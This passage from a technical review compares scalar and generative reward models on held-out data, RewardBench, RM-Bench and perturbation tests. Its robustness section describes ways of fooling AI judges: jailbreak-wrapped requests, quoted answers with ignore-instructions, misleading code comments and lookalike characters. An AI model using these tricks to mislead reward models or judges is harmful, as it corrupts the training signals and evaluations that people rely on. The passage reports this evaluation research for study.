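(The 81.9% above is the DPO judge's score after its second round.) The judge in the last row is as good as the DPO judge on held-out pairs, but on RewardBench it is 13 points worse after UltraFeedback training and 21 points worse after UltraInteract training. Its RewardBench score fell with every round. With UltraInteract, it dropped from 68.6% to 61.4% to 58.2% while accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising. A developer looking only at held-out accuracy would have chosen this judge over the DPO judge on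 UltraInteract. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the imitated rationales were too unlike what the judge would write by itself, so it could reproduce them on familiar pairs but judged poorly when a new pair needed a new argument.

The paper gives two RewardBench accuracy figures for the untrained judge, 75.2% and 77.8%. DPO training added roughly four to seven points, depending on which figure is used, so the judge had most of its accuracy on unfamiliar data before training. The other two methods either left that accuracy about the same or lowered it.

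These results may also be unstable. The side experiment from the previous section took only the first round of rationales from a stronger model. When Llama 3.1 70B supplied them, RewardBench accuracy fell from 77.1% to 63.4% over three rounds, although UltraFeedback accuracy hardly changed. When GPT-4 supplied them, the same procedure raised RewardBench accuracy from 69.6% to 78.3%. I would not expect a rerun to reproduce any single figure here to within a point or two.

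### Later comparisons with the same starting model

Newer work repeats the comparison on harder tests. Lee and colleagues trained a plain scalar model and a plain generative one from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, as baselines for their hybrid LatentRM. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues trained one of each from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which the previous section covered, has such a pair based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. All the generative models in this table write reasoning first:

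| Work | Starting model | Test | Scalar | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahan and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1 8B | Held-out pairs | 73–74% | 73.9% |
| | | RewardBench | Below 78.9% | 81.9% |
| Mahan and colleagues, UltraInteract | Llama 3.1 8B | Held-out pairs | About 94% | 90.2% |
| | | RewardBench, reasoning section | Below 50% | 87.2% |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Held-out rankings (Kendall's tau) | 0.673 | 0.588 |
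| | | RM-Bench | 75.7% | 81.3% |
| | | PPE Correctness | 65.8% | 64.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | RM-Bench and JudgeBench | Lower | Clearly higher |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Llama 3.3 70B | RM-Bench | 78.5% | 72.5% |
| | | JudgeBench | 68.9% | 53.4% |

The scalar model matches or beats the generative model on held-out data in every comparison. Results on other data are mixed, partly because the comparisons differ in their details.

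Lee and colleagues trained on about 43,000 examples from five datasets that cover general requests, mathematics, science and code, safety, and pairs designed to mislead a judge. They first tried to remove examples that could be ranked from surface features of the text. They trained small networks to predict the rankings from those features and discarded the 40% of examples that the networks predicted best. This should have put any model that relies on surface features at a disadvantage, but the scalar model still led on all five held-out sets. Kendall's tau is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. Without ties, a tau of 0.673 means about 84% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.588 means about 79%.

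On RM-Bench the generative model led by 5.6 points, nearly all of it from one subject:

| RM-Bench | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 71.9% | 71.1% | 65.0% | 94.8% | 86.7% | 78.7% | 61.6% |
| Generative | 75.0% | 90.9% | 66.4% | 93.1% | 86.2% | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Untrained judge | 69.6% | 85.0% | 65.5% | 90.9% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 66.7% |

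The benchmark's average gives each subject equal weight, so the 19.8-point gap in mathematics accounts for almost 90% of the generative model's lead. The gaps in the other three subjects nearly cancel out. The lead is similarly concentrated by style, with the scalar model half a point ahead when style favours the right answer and 14 points behind when it favours the wrong one.

The last row shows that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, as an untrained judge, already scored 85.0% on mathematics. The scalar model, which starts from the same model but generates no text, scored 71.1% after training on 15,000 mathematics examples. The scalar design lost some of the language model's ability to judge mathematics, and the training data did not make up for it. In chat and safety, the scalar model scored higher than the untrained judge.

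PPE Correctness, the second unfamiliar test, comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* and contains about 2,500 prompts with five pairs each. The generative model again did better on mathematics, scoring 85.6% against the scalar model's 76.1%. On code it scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, while the scalar model scored 59.5%. On following checkable instructions, it scored 52.3% and the scalar model 64.1%. The untrained judge beat both models on average, with 67.2%. The scalar model's average was 1.8 points higher than the generative model's, although Lee and colleagues conclude that the scalar model's advantage no longer holds on unfamiliar data. They trained each model only once, so a gap this small is weak evidence that either model is better.

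The two tests are also only partly unfamiliar, because the five training datasets cover much the same subjects. The main differences are which models wrote the answers and how the answers were paired. This is a realistic shift for a reward model, but a smaller one than moving from logic problems to safety questions.

The hybrids did best. LatentRM, in which a scalar head reads a written critique, scored 82.8% on RM-Bench and 72.1% on PPE Correctness, where it beat the scalar model by about six points. A simpler hybrid with separate objectives for critique and score reached 81.7% and 71.9%, so most of the gain on both tests came from giving the scalar head a critique to read, and little came from how the critique was optimised. But the plain scalar model was still the best at checkable instructions, where LatentRM scored only 55.4%.

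The last two works in the table contradict each other more directly. Both used about 40,000 preference pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset, yet the generative model won in *RRC* and the scalar model won in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. *RRC* notes that two earlier works had found the same pattern it did. The starting models differ greatly in size, and the generative models also received very different information. In *RRC*, both models were trained on the same labels to keep the comparison controlled, but the generative model also learned from tens of thousands of explanations written by the annotators. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the generative model learned from numerical ratings alone. The comparison in *RRC* therefore supports a claim about generative models trained with explanations, which is useful to a developer who has explanations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

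A broader review, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), supports Lee and colleagues' results on mathematics. It surveys the published comparisons between scalar and generative reward models with the same base model. The generative models typically did better on some reasoning tasks, especially when the reward model had to select the best of several answers or guide a search for one. Liu, Xu and colleagues also found that many reward models, particularly scalar ones, lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. The survey leaves out work on preferences and alignment that doesn't focus on reasoning, so it doesn't show whether generative models are also better at judging everyday writing, such as letters.

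### Do generative models lead across published systems?

Comparisons with a shared starting model are scarce, and most published evidence sets finished systems side by side. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, compiled results for about 25 reward models on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. Their verdict on ordinary generative models, a group that includes prompted judges such as GPT-4o, was that they did not consistently beat scalar ones. Models trained to reason at length did better, but only the larger ones. A selection of the results:

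| Model | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 95.1% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 92.5% | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Prompted judge | 86.7% | 72.5% | 73.8% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Reasoning judge | 75.2% | 64.7% | 53.1% |
| RRM-32B | Reasoning judge | 91.2% | 84.0% | 70.0% |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | Reasoning judge | 91.0% | 85.0% | 71.8% |
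| BR-RM-Qwen-14B | Reasoning judge | 92.1% | 85.9% | 74.7% |

JudgeLRM-7B has a lower average than any scalar model that Jiao and colleagues list. RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B, another small reasoning judge, averages 73.9%, while the 8-billion-parameter scalar model in the table averages 77.5%. Jiao and colleagues conclude from results like these that reasoning brings clear gains only above 14 billion parameters. But their own 8-billion-parameter judge averages 82.6%. It starts from Qwen3-8B, which is newer than the base models of the weak small judges, so the quality of the starting model and the training procedure probably matter more than size.

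Most of the reasoning judges' advantage comes from RM-Bench. Without it, the scalar INF-ORM averages 82.8% over the two remaining benchmarks, while RRM-32B averages 80.6% and the larger BR-RM averages 83.4%. INF-ORM has 70 billion parameters and the models also differ in training data, so a gap of half a point isn't good evidence of a difference between designs. The advantage on RM-Bench is consistent with the controlled comparisons, in which reasoning judges were strongest on that benchmark's mathematics and on its elaborately styled wrong answers.

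BR-RM (branch-and-rethink reward model) also shows how much a judge's accuracy depends on the way it reasons. In a first pass, it selects a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems in each answer. In a second pass, it rereads the answers with those problems in mind and gives its verdict. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for a wrong verdict and a larger one for a wrong format. Jiao and colleagues then trained versions with parts missing. Without the second pass, the 14-billion-parameter judge lost 3.7 points on RMB, nearly its whole lead over the best scalar model there. Keeping the second pass but removing the selected criteria lowered accuracy by up to 2.8 points.

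Versions with three or four reasoning passes were less accurate than the version with two. Jiao and colleagues suspect that a judge that checks an answer too many times starts to find errors that don't exist.

### Better training for scalar models

The scalar models in that comparison are mostly from 2024, and scalar models have since improved on RM-Bench. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 70.1% there. Its successor, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, has the same design and size but scores 92.8% in *Skill-RM*, above every reasoning judge in the table. Its developers focused on curating much more preference data. The gain of almost 23 points is larger than any gap between designs on RM-Bench reported in this section.

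Among trained reward models, the best generative and scalar ones also score nearly the same on RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench (see the *Skill-RM* figures in the first section). Large general-purpose models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' more lenient test. But none of the scalar models here starts from a model that strong, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from writing a judgment and how much from using a far more capable model. That may not matter to a developer who only needs accurate verdicts on difficult questions, for whom the large judge is the better choice if the cost is acceptable.

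A scalar model can also learn more from each example. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, from the 2026 ICLR conference, proposes training one model on two tasks at once. One linear layer learns from preference pairs as usual. A second learns to predict human ratings of separate attributes, such as correctness or verbosity, from the same hidden vector. In outline, the loss adds the two errors:

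loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + sum over attributes of (predicted rating − human rating)²

To see why this could help on new data, suppose that in most training pairs the chosen answer is both more correct and longer. A model that rewards length would then fit the preference labels about as well as one that rewards correctness. If the model is also trained on separate human ratings of correctness and verbosity, its hidden vector has to represent the two separately, and the preference layer can then rely on correctness.

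The paper reports that existing defences against reward hacking work poorly when the test data differ from the reward model's training data, and that the attribute ratings help in this case. Good attribute ratings are scarce, and a model trained on them alone tends to score answers poorly, but adding the preference task compensates for this. With both tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline. Like the Skywork result, this suggests that some of the apparent limits of the scalar design come from its usual training data. The generative models that transferred best also learned from more than labels, using either explanations or their own failed rationales.

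### Testing scorers where they disagree

Developers can target a fixed benchmark, so a high score on it may reflect training data that resemble the benchmark. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, tried to avoid this by choosing the test items after the reward models had scored a large pool of answers. They selected the pairs of answers on which two reward models disagreed most, and asked a stronger judge which model was right.

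They took prompts from six existing benchmarks and had them rewritten into more complex variants, so that a reward model was less likely to have seen them in training. They sampled 1,000 of these prompts and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored every answer. Because each model has its own scale, Luo and colleagues rescaled its scores so that its lowest became 0 and its highest 1. For two reward models A and B and two answers to the same prompt, the disagreement is then

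discrepancy = | [A(answer 1) − A(answer 2)] − [B(answer 1) − B(answer 2)] |

For example, if model A scores the two answers 0.9 and 0.3 and model B scores them 0.4 and 0.7, the gaps are 0.6 and −0.3, and the discrepancy is 0.9. If both models score answer 1 higher by 0.6, the discrepancy is zero and the answer pair doesn't help distinguish the models. The test set had 450 items, made up of the ten answer pairs with the largest discrepancies from each of the 45 possible pairings of reward models. Claude Sonnet 4 was the gold-standard judge, and a Bradley-Terry model converted the wins and losses into a ranking.

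The ranking is very different from the benchmark rankings. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an older model that scores only 67.3% on RM-Bench, came first and agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its items. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that fixed benchmarks overestimate its robustness. The other two second-generation Skywork models reached 26.0% and 37.6%, and the first-generation model with 8 billion parameters reached 44.1%.

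Skywork-Reward-V2's score of 24.9% means that it lost about three quarters of its most extreme disagreements with the other nine reward models. It could still be right on the great majority of ordinary pairs. The average over all ten models has to be close to 50% (it is 49.9%) however good they are, because when two models prefer different answers, one wins and the other loses.

The rescaling may also have affected the result. Suppose model B once gave a very odd answer an extremely low score. That score becomes 0, and all of B's other scores crowd together near 1, with small gaps between them. The largest discrepancies between A and B will then be on pairs where A has a large gap. This favours A, because the comparison mostly uses the pairs on which A is most confident and rarely those on which B is. A model with B's score distribution could therefore rank low without being less accurate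 overall. Three models from the same family all placed in the bottom four, and a shared score distribution could explain that as easily as a shared failure to generalise.

Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the 92.8% on RM-Bench, and it weakens the case that curated data alone has solved the scalar model's problem with unfamiliar inputs. It doesn't show that a generative model would have done better, because all ten models compared return real-valued scores, and the only LLM judge involved was used to decide which of them was right. A judge that grades one answer at a time could be tested in the same way, although its coarse grades would need to be rescaled carefully.

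## Why would writing out a judgment change how a scorer generalises?

The best-supported reason is that a written analysis lets a model do more work on a pair before it commits to a verdict. This helps most with problems that take several steps to check, and it seems to depend on what kind of reasoning the judge learned from. Two other explanations are that a judge keeps useful abilities along with its original text output layer, and that its lead comes from voting. Different comparisons can tell these explanations apart:

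| Explanation | Comparison | Result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The text output layer preserves abilities | Scalar model and verdict-only judge, same starting model and data | The judge is better on new data even without reasoning |
| Reasoning adds computation | One judge with and without reasoning | Reasoning helps, mainly on problems with several steps |
| A judge's own reasoning stays usable on new inputs | Judges trained on their own rationales and on another model's | They may match on held-out pairs, but the first is better on new data |
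| Voting averages out errors | One verdict and many verdicts from the same judge | The lead disappears with one verdict |

### How a scalar head learns a shortcut

Suppose a hidden vector has only two entries, correctness and length. In every training pair, the chosen answer is correct and long, with vector (1, 2), and the rejected answer is wrong and short, with vector (0, 0). The length entry is larger because we assume the language model represents length more strongly. The reward is a weighted sum of the two entries, and both weights start at zero.

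Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive how one training step changes a linear head when the hidden vectors stay fixed:

change in weights = step size × g × (chosen vector − rejected vector)

Here g is the probability the model gave the rejected answer, which is 0.5 at the start. With a step size of 1, the weights become 0.5 for correctness and 1 for length. The chosen answer now scores 2.5 and the rejected answer scores 0, so the model gives the chosen answer a 92% chance of being preferred.

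On new data, the model compares a short correct answer (1, 0) with a long wrong one (0, 2). It scores them 0.5 and 2, which gives the correct answer only an 18% chance. More training on pairs like the original training pairs keeps the weights in the same ratio and makes the model more confident in its mistake. Testing on held-out pairs can't reveal the problem, because the correct answer is longer in those too. Adding pairs in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one would fix it, because their effect on the length weight cancels that of the other pairs.

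The explanations in the first three rows of the table above correspond to changes in this example:

| Case | Weights after one step | Short correct answer | Long wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head starting from zero | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Output layer that already favours correctness, starting from 2 and 0 | 2.12 and 0.24 | 2.12 | 0.48 |
| Written analysis raises the correctness entry from 1 to 4 | 2 and 1 | 8 | 2 |
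| Same training, but the judge's own analysis on new data raises it only to 1 | 2 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

The second row applies to a verdict-only judge, whose preference for "A" over "B" is also a weighted sum of hidden-vector entries. Its weights come from the original language model, so they may already favour the correct answer. But after about 40 steps on the same pair, the length weight would be large enough for the judge to choose the long wrong answer. This may explain why the verdict-only judge trained on UltraInteract did worse than the untrained Llama model on RewardBench's reasoning section. Real training also changes the hidden vectors, so the example only illustrates the mechanism.

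### Does keeping the text output layer help?

A verdict-only judge and a scalar model have nearly the same training objective, as Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, show. Let Z_A and Z_B be the scores that the output layer gives to the tokens "A" and "B" before the model converts them into probabilities. Ignoring all other tokens,

P(A) = exp(Z_A) / (exp(Z_A) + exp(Z_B)) = sigmoid(Z_A − Z_B)

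If the labeler chose A, the loss −log P(A) equals −log sigmoid(Z_A − Z_B). This is the Bradley-Terry loss with token scores in place of rewards.

GRAM adds *label smoothing*, which sets the target probability of the correct letter slightly below 1. With a smoothing factor ε, the loss is

−(1 − ε) log P(A) − ε log P(B) = −log sigmoid(Z_A − Z_B) + ε (Z_A − Z_B)

The extra term penalises large gaps. At GRAM's setting of ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when P(A) is 0.9, which is a gap of about 2.2. Without smoothing, a wider gap always lowers the loss. In the example above, smoothing would almost immediately stop the training of the judge with good initial weights, before length could dominate. It wouldn't help the scalar head, whose weights have the wrong ratio from the first step.

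So the loss can't be why a verdict-only judge generalises differently from a scalar model. The remaining differences are the judge's initial output weights and its input, which contains an instruction and both answers. The judge computes both token scores in one pass over that input, so the verdict can still depend on the order of the answers.

GRAM includes a comparison of models trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 400,000 preference pairs:

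| Model | Held-out pairs | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Scalar, with an added text-prediction loss | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| Verdict-only judge | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

HHH-Alignment tests whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers. The verdict-only judge was worse than the plain scalar model on familiar data and better on both unfamiliar tests, as the output-layer explanation predicts. The scalar model in the second row gives a closer test because it was also trained to predict text. That training closed more than half of the gap with the judge on RewardBench. But with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, adding it lowered RewardBench accuracy from 72.8% to 71.2%.

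Wang and colleagues suggest instead that a scalar model overfits easily because its task is simple. A judge reads an instruction and two answers in one prompt, which they think makes the task harder and noisier and so encourages the model to generalise. Their comparison can't separate this effect from that of the output layer, because the judge and the scalar model differ in both task and output layer.

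One clearer benefit of the text output layer is that the model can learn from answers without preference labels. Before its preference training, GRAM learns to write two answers to each prompt. Most of its 5.1-point lead over the verdict-only judge comes from this stage, since label smoothing alone added only 0.7 points. In a separate test, the researchers trained reward models on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries. A model without the earlier stage scored 56.5%, while GRAM scored 71.6%, or 67.4% when everything related to summarisation was removed from its unlabelled data.

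### Rewards read from the words of the answer

The *implicit reward* is a useful test of whether a text output layer is enough for good generalisation, because it is computed entirely from that layer. It applies the quantity β log [P / P_ref] from the DPO loss to the answer itself, without a judging instruction or a verdict, so an answer scores highly if training has made its words more probable. Razin and colleagues trained implicit and scalar reward models from the same language models, with the same data and Bradley-Terry loss, and found that the implicit ones relied more on the exact wording of answers.

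Their argument compares what one training step does to the reward of a new answer. For a scalar head, the change is

step size × g × h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where h is a hidden vector and the dot product is large when two vectors point the same way. Wording matters only through the hidden vectors, and a paraphrase usually has a similar vector to the original. The formula for the implicit reward instead has a term for every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in the training answers. Each term includes a factor that, for the chosen answer, is positive if the two tokens are identical and often negative if they are different words that would fit in the same place. The probabilities of all tokens must add up to 1, so making "yes" more likely leaves less for "certainly". Training can therefore lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the chosen one.

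The paper also contains a proof that, in a simplified case with fixed hidden vectors and one-token answers, an implicit reward model stays at 50% accuracy on tokens absent from its training data, however long it trains.

In a small experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers were sentences such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Scalar and implicit reward models both learned the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly", the scalar models scored 100% and the implicit ones about 2%, so training had pushed the implicit rewards for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

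One competing explanation was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write correct answers, which is harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the task of finding a closed route that visits every point of a graph once. Their implicit model couldn't write a single valid route, but it preferred the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more often than the scalar model did.

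They also tested a verdict-only judge. Its prompt contained one answer and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its reward was the probability of "Yes". The following averages cover six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Scalar | Yes/No judge | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
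| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |

Judges don't share the weakness of implicit rewards under rewording, because a judge reads the answer as input and expresses its preference through a separate verdict token. The answer's own words don't have to become more probable. In the paper's analysis, the Yes/No judge's reward changes mainly through hidden vectors, as a scalar model's does. The judge wrote no reasoning in these tests, so the results don't show how a reasoning judge would have performed.

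The results weaken the output-layer explanation. After training on UltraFeedback, the Yes/No judge was no better than the scalar model on either kind of unfamiliar data, even though it kept its text output layer. After training on mathematics, it was better on chat and code but worse on other mathematics. GRAM's verdict-only judge did much better against its scalar counterpart, perhaps because it read both answers together or because it had 400,000 training pairs instead of at most 2,000. Reading both answers together can't be the whole explanation, since Mahan and colleagues' verdict-only judge beat PairRM, a classifier that also reads them together. So the output layer may help when a judge compares two answers, but the evidence is mixed.

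Implicit rewards were the most accurate on mathematics and code after UltraFeedback training. Their lead came entirely from RewardBench, where they scored 73.7% on mathematics against the scalar models' 51.3%. The two were level on RewardMATH. RewardBench's correct and incorrect mathematics solutions differ in style (see the previous section), which may have helped a reward that is sensitive to wording.

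### More computation per answer

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A scalar model or verdict-only judge therefore scores in a single pass over the input. A reasoning judge does another pass for every token it writes, and can build on intermediate results such as "the second step divides by zero".

Mahan and colleagues' untrained Llama judge scored 60.6% on RewardBench when it named an answer immediately and 75.2% when it reasoned first and took a majority of 32 verdicts. It had its original output layer in both cases, so that layer alone didn't make the model's knowledge available to an immediate verdict.

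Among the trained judges in the previous section, the benefit of reasoning depended on the subject. Removing it lowered the RewardBench score by three points after UltraFeedback training, but lowered the score on the benchmark's reasoning section by 16 points after UltraInteract training. Lee and colleagues' generative model also gained most of its lead in mathematics.

Further evidence comes from a related task, *value estimation*, in which a value model, or critic, reads an unfinished solution and predicts how likely the policy is to finish it correctly. Some reinforcement learning algorithms use these predictions to work out which steps deserve credit. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary critics, which have a scalar head, with a generative critic that reasons before giving a score from 0 to 10.

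One argument for writing out a judgment comes from complexity theory. In a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Most theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Researchers have constructed tasks whose value functions are among the hardest problems in P. A bigger model of the same kind would have the same single-pass limit, but a transformer that writes enough intermediate steps can solve every problem in P. This is a worst-case argument, and it doesn't show that judging an ordinary mathematics solution is that hard.

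Their experiments agree with the argument's prediction about size. Scalar critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all had about the same error, while the generative critic's error fell as the model grew. The researchers then tested trained critics on data increasingly unlike the training problems. Error here is the mean squared difference between the predicted and measured chance of success:

| Test data | Shift from training | Scalar critic | Generative critic | Reduction in error |
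|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (training source) | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH500 (easier mathematics) | Mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME24 (harder mathematics) | Moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA (science questions) | High | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's relative advantage was at least about twice as large on all three unfamiliar datasets as on familiar data. But the scalar critic's error was lower on AIME24 and GPQA than on familiar data, so its error did not consistently rise with distance from its training data. On AIME24 this may be because the policy fails most of the problems, which makes its chance of success easier to predict. The generative critic's largest absolute improvement over the scalar critic was on MATH500, where the shift was mild.

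The generative critic's prompt also gave it extra information: the policy's size and recent average success rate. In a separate test, removing these hints raised its error from 0.051 to 0.058. That increase is about half of the gap between the two critics on familiar data and a quarter of the gap on AIME24, so the hints probably explain only part of the generative critic's advantage.

Reasoning without training was also not enough. GPT-5, prompted with the same hints, had an error of 0.129, roughly twice the trained scalar critic's error on familiar data. Shan and colleagues attribute this to the task, which requires a critic to know what a particular policy can do. A reward model only has to judge the answer it is given, so the size of these gains may not carry over to reward models.

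### Whose reasoning the judge learns from

Writing an analysis helps only if the analysis is a good guide to the verdict, and training can make it a worse guide. In Mahan and colleagues' experiments, a judge trained to imitate rationales from a model that had been given the label matched the DPO judge on held-out pairs but did far worse on RewardBench. One possible explanation, illustrated by the last row of the worked example, is that the judge learns to rely on clear analyses in training but writes weaker ones on new inputs, so the length of the answers affects its verdicts again.

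Those rationales could have done harm because they were unlike the judge's own writing or because their author had seen the correct verdict. In a run that helps separate these explanations, the researchers trained a judge only on rationales that GPT-4 had written without seeing the verdict, keeping those that reached the correct one. This judge scored 70.5% on RewardBench, compared with 77.3% for a judge after one round of training on its own rationales. Rationales from another model can therefore do harm even when their author didn't know the answer. However, the judge trained on GPT-4's rationales was also weak on held-out pairs, so its problem wasn't limited to unfamiliar kinds of data.

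Training a judge on its own rationales can also lower its accuracy, as a first round starting from Llama 3.1 70B did on RewardBench. Only DPO clearly improved on the untrained judge, so learning to avoid bad rationales probably matters as well.

### What voting can and cannot correct

Voting removes errors that vary from one sample to the next. Suppose a judge reaches the correct verdict on a pair in 60% of its analyses, independently each time. The majority of 31 verdicts is correct about 87% of the time. If only 40% of its analyses are correct, the majority is correct about 13% of the time, so voting makes the result worse.

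When Mahan and colleagues trained their judges on UltraFeedback, the reasoning judge's whole lead over the verdict-only judge came from voting. When they trained them on UltraInteract, voting added less than five points, but the two judges were 16 points apart on RewardBench's reasoning section. Voting also cannot correct a learned shortcut. If a judge prefers the longer answer in most of its analyses, taking a vote over them will make it choose that answer even more consistently.

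## Do harmless changes of wording, layout or length change the score?

Harmless changes of wording, layout or length can change the scores of both scalar models and LLM judges. Stray punctuation and typing errors usually lower accuracy by a few points, while swapped answer formats or misleading comments in code can lower it by tens of points. Judges that give only a verdict were more robust than scalar models to some of these changes. But the difference in robustness between two judges of the same size can be far larger than the difference between the average judge and the average scalar model.

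### Twenty-eight changes to the same test

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Nine use fixed templates, ten imitate noise in real text (such as typing errors), and nine target code, mathematics or safety. For example, one paraphrase changes the ocean animals prompt from the first section to "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea" and the better answer to "Shark and dolphin." A scorer that ranked the original answer higher should still rank this one higher.

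The comparison covered seven scalar models with 3 to 27 billion parameters and three generative models, one with 8 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. All ten scored the same items. The generative models received both answers and output a single letter to indicate the better one, without writing any analysis.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after each change. The averages come from the paper's results for individual models. The last two columns compare a scalar model and a generative one from the same developer, Skywork, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. They compare the designs more fairly than the averages do, because the two models are the same size.

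| Change | Seven scalar models | Three generative models | Skywork scalar, 8B | Skywork generative, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and answers | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A letter deleted from 30% of words | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Python code compressed, with variables renamed | 5 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 10 | 12 | 23 | 15 |
| Better answer quoted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 20 | 11 | 9 | 13 |
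| Prompt written in a simple letter cipher (Rot-13) | 27 | 12 | 25 | 14 |
| The other answer's code added after the end of each program | 55 | 34 | 78 | 35 |
| "# bad" after each line of correct code, "# good" after each line of wrong code | 61 | 56 | 71 | 76 |

In all of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution has its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one has it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of the scalar Skywork model fell from 95% to 73%, and that of a generative Skywork model with 70 billion parameters fell from 97% to 83%. The scalar InternLM2 model with 20 billion parameters was unaffected. Some models of both kinds had therefore been using the format to recognise correct answers, which supports the earlier suspicion that differences in style distort RewardBench's mathematics scores.

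The added code can never run, because it comes after the program has returned its result. With this code added, the Skywork scalar model chose the correct program in only 15% of pairs, while the generative version still did so in 62%. Each answer now contained both programs, and the scalar model seems to have given more weight to the one that came last.

The comments misled nearly every model, and eight of the ten fell below 50% accuracy. When Wu and colleagues instead put "# bad" after every line of both answers, most models lost little accuracy. The models were therefore misled because they treated what the comments said as evidence about the code, even though anyone can write "good" next to a faulty line.

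The cipher test encodes only the prompt, so a scorer that can't decode it has to judge the answers without knowing the question. Both cipher averages for the generative models are better than those for the scalar models, and the gap also appears in the Skywork pair.

Some changes hurt scalar and generative models about equally. Wu and colleagues replaced letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e". This lowered the Skywork scalar model's accuracy from 90% to 59%, and the 70-billion-parameter generative model's from 92% to 59%.

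The two largest generative models differed most on safety. In the safety pairs, the better answer refuses a harmful request, and the change wraps that request in a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model ignore its rules. Under one jailbreak, the accuracy of Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B fell from 91% to 8%, while the Skywork model of the same size fell only from 92% to 89%. The scalar models also varied, with InternLM2 falling from 87% to 32%, so design alone clearly does not explain how well a scorer resists jailbreaks.

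A small drop in accuracy can also hide instability. QRM-Llama3.1-8B, a scalar model, often became more accurate after a change. Appending phrases such as "and true is true" raised its accuracy from 71% to 83%, even though the phrases have no bearing on which answer is better. Scores on the original items also don't reliably identify the best model. The scalar model that was most accurate on those items lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes.

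Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, so it doesn't detect changes that move both rewards without reversing their order. Wu and colleagues found large shifts of this kind. They are harmless when a developer uses the rewards only to pick the better answer, but they can matter in reinforcement learning.

Some of the changes are less harmless than intended. A paraphrase can alter the meaning slightly, and in one speech-recognition example "Dolphin and shark" became "Dolphin in Shark". Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of the machine-made changes by hand, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to real changes in meaning.

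### Does written reasoning make a judge more stable?

None of the generative models in that comparison wrote any reasoning. A reasoning judge could decode a cipher before comparing the answers, or check a line of code instead of relying on its comment. But it could also repeat the comment in its analysis and reach the wrong verdict as a result.

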